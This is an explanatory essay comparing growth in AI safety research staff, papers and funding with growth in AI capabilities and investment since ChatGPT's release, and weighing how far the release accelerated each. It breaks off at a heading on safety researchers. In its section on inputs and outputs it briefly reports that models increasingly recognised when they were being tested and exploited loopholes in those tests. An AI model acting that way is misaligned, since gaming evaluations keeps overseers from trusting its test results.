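# Comparing growth in AI safety capacity with growth in AI capabilities

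## What is being compared, and why did ChatGPT raise the question?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary language, to the public on 30 November 2022. Its success drew a great deal of money and effort into building stronger AI systems. It also drew people and funding into AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers and funders who take such harm seriously still disagree about which effect matters more.

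Their disagreement rests on the assumptions that AI systems will at some point be powerful enough to do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. If so, safety researchers need to learn how to control these systems before they arrive. ChatGPT's release may well have shortened the time left for that research, but also brought in more researchers, which lets the field do more in the time that remains.

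### The release and its early spread

ChatGPT was technically modest. OpenAI made it by adjusting a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) whose original training had ended in early 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers by quality, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI trained the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI released the chatbot for free as a research preview and listed its faults, including plausible but wrong answers.

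OpenAI's staff did not expect much of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who traced the chatbot's origins through people inside the company. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, for early 2023. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and in mid-November they told employees to have one ready in two weeks. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023). OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

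*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters article, reported an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. The estimate is open to doubt, though the growth was exceptional even by lower figures. Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, whereas UBS estimated 13 million daily visitors. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the lower number of users more, because the higher one came from Similarweb, a firm that estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect.

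### Faster development and more safety research

ChatGPT's release did not in itself make any AI system more capable, because the underlying model was already months old. The argument that it hastened powerful AI is about how others reacted. Microsoft agreed a deal with OpenAI that Roose put at $10 billion. Google declared a "code red" and, according to an internal memo cited by Fortune (2023), asked one of its AI teams to prioritise a response. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for launching AI products, and it released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, ChatGPT's release probably pushed other companies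 to deploy their systems.

Such investment pays for computing power and staff, and competition gives companies a reason to spend less time on checks. Stronger systems may therefore arrive sooner than they otherwise would have.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is the clearest individual case on the safety side. In 2019 he read a book-length argument about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI, but carried on with his research much as before. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures, then grew increasingly impressed within a month or two. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but by the summer of 2023 he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.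 TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reported that he intended to move towards technical safety research, and he has since done so. Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, describe his project to build an AI system that answers truthfully and has no goals of its own.

In Alexander Berger's account, attention to AI risk grew much faster than funding. Berger runs Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has funded work on AI risk since 2015. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) reported a huge surge of interest in catastrophic risks from AI and pointed to new government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. But he saw little philanthropic money arriving from other funders, and his own organisation's expansion in catastrophic risks during 2023 consisted more of hiring than of larger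 grants.

Investors and worried scientists were both reacting to the release of ChatGPT. Any release that alarmed the scientists would probably have interested investors too, so people tend to judge the two effects together.

### The main terms

**Capabilities** are what an AI system can do and how well; the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the term similarly. A model that can write a whole working program is more capable than one that can only find an error in someone else's program. In this debate, the word also covers the research and investment that extend what systems can do, such as Microsoft's funding of OpenAI.

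**Safety capacity** means the people, money, computing power and skill available to reduce risks from advanced AI. A physicist who retrains to study neural networks adds to it, as does the grant that pays for her computers.

**Alignment** is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other safety work has different aims, such as stopping people from using a model to build a weapon. The term "alignment" has no settled definition. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings, the simplest being that a system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) quotes a more demanding definition from Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who reserved the word for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial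 goals. The choice of definition affects any count of the field, because an engineer who makes a commercial chatbot follow instructions better is working on alignment under the first definition but may not be under the second.

**Timelines** are estimates of how long it will be until AI is powerful enough to transform or endanger society. Bengio's timeline shortened from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years. This change in his beliefs is separate from any change in the actual date, since ChatGPT could have persuaded him that human-level AI was near without making it arrive any sooner.

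The **counterfactual** here is what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released when and as it was. The public would plausibly have met a similar product somewhat later, perhaps from another company, since OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 and some chatbots within months, its executives expected competition, and Meta had already put out a chatbot that flopped. Only the difference between that course of events and the real one counts as an effect of the release. The same comparison applies to safety work. Bengio also mentions GPT-4 and his own work on machine reasoning among the things that changed his mind, so he might have turned to safety in 2023 even without ChatGPT's release.

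### Inputs and outputs

Most of the figures people cite in this debate measure inputs (researchers, dollars and computing power). The purpose of these inputs is to solve technical problems and, in the end, reduce risk. Those outputs can grow at a very different rate from the inputs.

One reason is diminishing returns. When clear data are lacking, Berger and his colleagues assume that the returns to grant-making are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of value. Going from $50 million to $100 million a year would then achieve as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, although the second step costs twice as much. A fourfold increase would be worth only twice as much as a doubling. This is a grant-maker's rule of thumb, and the true curve for AI safety could be steeper or flatter. Capabilities research may also have diminishing returns,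 so even a reliable ratio of spending between the two fields would not measure their relative progress.

Safety work can also become harder while the effort put into it grows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. It also found that reliable testing before release became harder over the same period, because models more often recognised that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. A count of safety documents would have shown progress in a year when one of the main methods for finding dangerous behaviour became less dependable.

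Outputs are also hard to measure. Researchers can test capabilities by giving a model mathematics problems or programming tasks and counting the correct answers, although the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Safety has fewer such tests, and some measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), found that scores on alignment tests largely follow a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. A rising score may therefore mean only that the model has become more capable.

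In an example from OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier, related model, replies that Columbus was very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506. This improvement could reasonably count as a safety gain, because the answer is more truthful, or as a capability gain, because ChatGPT has a better grasp of the facts.

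### Two sides without a common unit

Even perfect figures for both sides would be hard to compare. People usually measure the gain to safety in researchers or dollars, and the harm from faster capabilities in weeks or months of lost time. There is no agreed way to convert between these units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The principle of differential technological development favours policies that speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but it doesn't provide a conversion rate.

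In an invented example, a field has 100 full-time researchers and ten years until AI becomes dangerously powerful. Some event immediately doubles the field to 200 researchers but brings the deadline one year closer. Without the event, the field would have done 100 × 10 = 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline. With it, the total is 200 × 9 = 1,800, so the event looks like a clear benefit.

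If the deadline is instead two years away at the start, the totals are 100 × 2 = 200 researcher-years without the event and 200 × 1 = 200 with it, so the doubling offsets the lost year. If the deadline is only eighteen months away, the field ends up with 100 researcher-years instead of 150. The same doubling and lost year can therefore produce a large gain, a tie or a loss, depending on how far away the deadline was at the start.

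What would have happened without the event can change the answer just as much. In the example with the ten-year deadline, if the field would have doubled anyway after two years, it would have put in 2 × 100 + 8 × 200 = 1,800 researcher-years without the event, the same as with it. The apparent gain of 800 researcher-years disappears because the event only brought forward growth that would have happened anyway.

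These calculations all make the strong assumption that every researcher-year is equally valuable. If the essential work consists of ten year-long steps, each dependent on the one before, no field, however large, can finish it in nine years. But if researchers can do little of value until they have powerful systems to study, and those systems also arrive a year sooner, the lost year comes from the earlier, least productive period, so losing it matters little.

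How people weigh ChatGPT's release depends on their views on four disputed questions. The first is whether extra researchers can make up for lost time, or whether some research must proceed step by step however many people are available. The second is how much safety research can achieve before there are highly capable AI systems to study. The third is how rapid growth affects a field. Some expect the average quality of work to fall, while others expect newcomers to bring skills the field lacked. The fourth is how much safety research can speed up capabilities, as RLHF arguably did when it made ChatGPT both less harmful and more useful.

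## How fast have safety work and AI capabilities grown since 2022?

Safety work and AI capabilities have both grown quickly since 2022, but nobody keeps official statistics on either. The safety figures come mostly from volunteers and funders, who define safety work differently. The capabilities figures come from tests of AI models and from spending by large technology companies. Few of these series go back to 2022, and some cover only a year or two.

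### People

In 2022 an analyst estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety, and in September 2025 the same analyst estimated about 1,100. Both figures are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Technical research grew from about 300 to 600 FTEs, and policy, governance and advocacy grew from about 100 to 500. By these estimates, technical research grew about 26% a year and the whole field grew about 40% a year.

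The analyst also fitted a curve to the yearly technical totals from 2010 to 2025, which gave a lower growth rate of 21% a year. That curve includes the 2010s, when the field grew slowly.

For the 2025 estimate, the analyst used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations and the non-technical list has 45. The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30, while OpenAI has 15.

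Researchers in the field raised several objections to the estimate. It covers people at organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments, as well as many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves safety institutes. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Some errors inflate the estimate. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI. Apart Research, a small research organisation, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

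Errors like these matter less for growth than for size if they stay about the same from year to year, but they may not have. The analyst knew of more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, and some of the additions already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent doubling may come from a more thorough search. The published list gives each organisation a founding year and a single staff figure. If the yearly totals use only those, the fitted curve misses any hiring by existing organisations, and all 15 of OpenAI's safety researchers are counted from 2016, which the list gives as the company's founding year.

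The estimate also stops before 2026, when funding rose steeply. If the growth rates of 2022 to 2025 had continued for another year, the field would now have roughly 750 technical FTEs and 1,500 in total. The real numbers may well be higher, since some organisations are expanding much faster. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to enter the field, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The research group Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

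No comparable series exists for people who work on capabilities. A 2023 estimate counted 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, and people still repeat the resulting ratio of about 300 to 1. The 300 came from the 2022 estimate described above. The 100,000 was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. It counted nearly everyone in machine learning as a capabilities researcher, including people who use the technology to study proteins or predict the weather. The ratio is now out of date, because the safety figure has at least doubled and nobody has re-estimated the capabilities figure.

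Better data on the whole AI workforce would only partly solve this. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that existing measures often group together AI jobs that need very different skills. Someone who installs a chatbot for a bank's customer service may count as an AI worker, but doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

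### Papers

In 2026, a research team classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. Safety papers made up 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
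| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, whose papers were not yet available. This should not distort the share of safety papers much, because that share is similar at all three conferences. Paper counts are complete only through 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers multiplied by about 2.5 each year, while the number of other papers grew by about a third each year.

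The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, is interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Alignment training is second, with 457 papers, and probably includes some work that also makes products more useful, as RLHF did for ChatGPT.

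Unlike the headcounts, this method applies the same rules to every year. But the model's input did not include the full papers, so it would miss a paper whose abstract doesn't mention its relevance to safety, and it might accept routine work described in the language of safety. If that language became more fashionable after 2022, some of the growth could be a change in how researchers describe their work.

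Safety also overlaps with the neighbouring classes. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts could go under safety or truthfulness, so the totals depend on which rule the team gave the model. The team published its rules and the model's reasoning for each paper, so other researchers can check individual decisions.

The team also didn't count workshop papers, preprints, company reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers are about AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm from an AI system even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Yet grant-makers at Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a group that pioneered the subject. Conference papers are therefore a better guide to how far safety has spread within academic machine learning than to the field as a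 whole.

### Money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of this growth comes from a few very large grants. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received in the previous four years. Each commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it, although the recipient may spend it over several years. Spending on safety research in 2026 will therefore be lower than the amount committed, and should keep rising for a while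 even if new grants level off.

Research also does not grow in proportion to funding. Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented staff. A group that doubles its budget this way may hire only a few more people. This may help explain why funding has grown so much faster than the number of researchers, although the headcount data also end a year earlier than the funding data.

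Three different totals for Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding are in circulation. Its own figure is $351 million, while the published grants from its main AI fund add up to $324 million. Manifund uses $409 million, which adds a second fund for global catastrophic risks. At the start of November 2026, the public grants list was missing the grant to Resolution. Comparing $409 million for 2025 with $1 billion for 2026 gives growth of about 2.4 times, whereas Coefficient Giving's own figures give at least 2.8 times.

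Other funders have grown as well. The amounts that Manifund lists for 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Without Coefficient Giving, the total rises from roughly $160 million to $850 million. In 2023, Berger had seen little money arriving from other philanthropists.

The totals for the two years do not rest on the same kind of evidence, however. The 2025 figures mostly describe grants already made, and many of those for 2026 are targets or guesses:

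- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, appears with $250 million. In June 2026 it said that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological and cyber threats. By November it had not published a list of recipients.
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, appears with $200 million. This was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down.
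- Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, appears with $100 million. That is the most it plans to give across all its subjects, including animal welfare.

Some money also appears twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't substantially change the overall picture. Growth also looks somewhat faster than it was because the list has no 2025 figure for Astralis, a foundation expected to give about $100 million in 2026.

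Figures for earlier years are scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, is one of the few funders with a longer record. Its grants totaled $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. The rapid growth in funding came late, and for several years funding depended heavily on a single donor.

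All these figures leave out AI companies' own spending on safety, which could easily exceed what some of the larger foundations give. Companies do not generally publish safety budgets, and any budget they did publish would depend on how they divided shared costs. The same engineers and computers may work on a safety experiment one week and a new product the next, and a company could count the training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests as either safety or product spending.

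Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such details private. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Companies would probably have similar objections to publishing a full account of their safety spending, since it would reveal how they divide their computing power.

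### What AI systems can do

The most widely discussed measure of capabilities is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

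METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The average of their successful times becomes the length of the task. (METR uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.) The AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

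p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

METR estimates *a* and *b* separately for each model. The chance of success is one half when a = b·log t, so the time horizon is the *t* for which log t = a/b.

The horizon is an average over tasks of uneven difficulty. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

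In its original study of models released between 2019 and early 2025, METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and re-estimated the newer models. When it combined these results with its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time was unchanged at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year.

Progress has since become much faster. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours. METR needed harder tasks to measure this because its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours.

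The measured growth holds up fairly well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

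Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. The finding therefore weakens comparisons with early models more than it weakens the evidence for the recent trend, where time horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

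The biggest limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Its human testers, like new employees or freelancers, would take longer than someone familiar with the project. METR has found that AI performs worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

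*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's results with published data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. The comparison relies on estimated METR horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, it suggests that when horizons on test tasks grow tenfold a year, the work AI does unaided can grow considerably more slowly.

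Other evidence also points to acceleration, with similar limits. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these subjects, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But it includes models that Anthropic had not released, which public tests cannot cover.

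### Spending on hardware and buildings

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital, meaning lasting assets such as buildings and computer chips (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). These plans total about $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

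These sums are a poor measure of capabilities research, although people often compare them with the safety budget because they are public and very large. Much of the equipment runs existing products for customers, and some of the money goes to things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Safety researchers also use some of the same data centres.

Capital spending also leaves out much capabilities research. Researchers' salaries count as running costs, and the four companies' accounts do not include what OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff. The accounts also do not reflect better training methods, which can make a model more capable without new hardware. But if chips or electricity become more expensive, spending rises without adding computing power.

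### Growth rates by measure

Funding for safety grew faster than spending on capabilities between 2025 and 2026. Listed philanthropic funding multiplied by about 3.3 and the four companies' capital spending by 1.8, although the companies still planned to spend about 400 times as much. Safety also grew faster when measured by conference papers. But AI time horizons grew tenfold a year, far faster than the number of technical safety staff, which multiplied by 1.26 a year.

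The last comparison compares an input with an output, and the periods differ. Comparing the number of people on each side would be most natural, but it is impossible without a reliable count of capabilities researchers. In the table, a factor of 2 means the quantity doubles every year.

| Measure | Period | Change | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Technical staff (FTEs) | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 1.26 |
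| All safety staff (FTEs) | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | 1.4 |
| Safety share of conference papers | 2022–2026 | 1.0% to 8.3% | 1.7 |
| Number of safety papers | 2022–2025 | 48 to 744 | 2.5 |
| Coefficient Giving commitments | 2024–2025 | $168 million to $351 million | 2.1 |
| Coefficient Giving commitments | 2025–2026 | $351 million to over $1 billion (expected) | at least 2.8 |
| Funders listed by Manifund | 2025–2026 | $570 million to $1.85 billion (expected) | 3.3 |
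| **Capabilities and AI in general** | | | |
| Conference papers not classed as safety | 2022–2025 | 4,950 to 11,505 | 1.3 |
| Capital spending of four companies | 2025–2026 | $410 billion to $740 billion (planned) | 1.8 |
| Time horizon, earlier trend | 2019–2025 | doubling every 196 days | 3.6 |
| Time horizon, recent trend | reported November 2026 | doubling every 3.6 months | 10 |

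## How much of that growth did ChatGPT's release cause?

Some of the growth since November 2022 would have happened without ChatGPT. Investment in AI was already rising, safety organisations were already hiring, and OpenAI had a stronger model on the way. Nobody can observe how much growth would have happened anyway, so people infer it from earlier trends, plans made before the release and the timing of later changes.

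The stronger model was GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had a similar effect on the public, ChatGPT mainly made events happen a few months earlier, including the alarm among scientists and the interest from investors.

### Estimates of the effect on capabilities

The most detailed estimates come from an online discussion in early 2023. One participant, who had led a team working on RLHF at OpenAI, was defending that work against a critic who thought it had helped set off a commercial race. Neither had data on what investors would otherwise have done, so their numbers are guesses.

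The critic first guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. The RLHF researcher at first thought this was about OpenAI alone and found it unreasonable. The critic meant the whole industry, and expected most of the increase to come from Google and other companies.

The researcher then objected that estimates like this tend to add up to more than there is to explain. GPT-3, good computer chips, Google's decisions and OpenAI's existence all affected investment too, and they can't each get credit for most of it. The critic replied with a rough calculation:

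- Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion.
- That total could easily vary by 50% from year to year, and about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Products therefore accounted for swings of $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of those swings, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

The researcher accepted this and corrected the arithmetic in the critic's favour. When many independent causes push investment up or down, they partly cancel out, so the typical net swing grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion would produce a typical net swing of √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion. Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without contradiction.

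$10 billion is a 2% to 5% increase on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. The researcher guessed that this would bring general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, one to two weeks closer. If the increase lasted only a year, the effect would be less than a week. Allowing for other effects, the researcher thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

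The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks more likely, mainly because the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does. A dollar spent on improving online advertising, for example, does little to bring general AI closer. The critic therefore multiplied the effect by 3 to 5, which turns one to two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. The critic raised the estimate further because ChatGPT might have greatly intensified competition, and because they expected the extra investment to attract more.

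Another participant thought the $200 billion to $500 billion total was far too high. If a large company put $50 billion into AI in one year, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salaries, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI at $300,000 each. That would be a quarter to a half of its workforce. This participant guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase. The researcher's estimate of one to two weeks would then grow in proportion to 8 to 10 weeks, which is within the critic's range. It would be wrong to apply the critic's multiplier as well, because the smaller total already leaves out much of the spending that does little for general AI.

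The researcher expected a short delay mainly because of GPT-4. In this view, ChatGPT had such an impact because few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and they would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. The researcher therefore thought the useful question was how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. The critic was less sure that a comparable chatbot would have appeared so soon, partly because hardly any company outside OpenAI had its own RLHF process. That argument depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, which is disputed.

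People also disagree about whether releasing a product some months early brings powerful AI forward by the same amount. One commentator thought this was a big assumption. Another agreed, but replied that an early release would, if anything, bring powerful AI forward by more, because early success attracts money and talent, which produce further advances.

Other estimates are much larger, but they answer different questions. One person guessed that the existence of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had shortened timelines by 3 to 5 months, mostly because it led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another guessed that systems like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later if OpenAI had never bet on scaling up language models. That guess compares the real world with one that lacks OpenAI's whole research programme. The estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks assume that the models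 existed and OpenAI only withheld the chatbot.

### What happened to investment and competition

Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Microsoft had planned its $10 billion investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023, and people often cite it as a reaction to ChatGPT. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email in April 2022, as the company prepared to invest, that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The companies began negotiating that summer.

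OpenAI was also under commercial pressure before the release. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before investing again. The rivalry with Google began earlier. GeekWire quotes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer said that Google's lead in training AI models had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

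ChatGPT's success may have affected the size or terms of the 2023 deal, but the records don't show whether it did. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Those documents date from after the release, so they can't show what Microsoft expected before it.

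After UBS published its user estimate, the critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. The records also show that around the end of January, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, less than half the UBS figure for daily visitors. That was all OpenAI's computers could handle, and the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. So even if the UBS figures overstate how many people were using ChatGPT, they don't overstate the interest in it.

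Big technology companies did not increase their capital spending in the first year after the release. The asset manager's chart in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* covers the companies that run the largest data centres:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
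| 2026 | $777 billion |

Although the total was flat in 2023, spending shifted towards AI. Amazon's cloud business cut its capital spending that year and doubled it the next, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes a surge in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. The surge is consistent with a quick reaction to ChatGPT, but the chipmaker Nvidia had also begun shipping a much more powerful generation of chips in late 2022.

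Over the next three years, spending came to about $970 billion more than if it had stayed at the 2023 level. If the release caused even 1% of that increase, it added almost $10 billion. So the critic's figure was modest if ChatGPT had any lasting effect on these companies. But most of the increase came after they had seen GPT-4 and several stronger models. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that five companies' spending grew about 70% a year from GPT-4's release through 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, so yearly totals can't separate their effects.

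A small change in timing can also account for a large sum. When spending grows 70% a year, shifting the whole curve one week earlier raises spending at any given time by about 1%, which would be about $8 billion in 2026. A shift of three and a half months, the gap between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, would account for about $110 billion of that year's spending.

The investment boom therefore doesn't show which estimate in weeks was better. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if it would have set off the same reaction, ChatGPT moved investment forward by at most about that much. For the critic's range of 8 to 16 weeks to be right, at least half of that shift would have to carry through to the arrival of powerful AI, unless early success compounds or ChatGPT changed the competition in a lasting way.

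The critic worried most about lasting competition, expecting regulation to become much harder with Microsoft and Google racing to build general AI. Google did speed up its launches after ChatGPT, and Microsoft pressed OpenAI to start charging users soon. Another participant expected some support for regulation from large companies, which can handle rules that burden smaller rivals, and from a public alarmed by sudden advances. The safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 are some evidence of that alarm, but they mostly test and study AI and have little power to restrain companies.

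### The effect on the number of safety researchers

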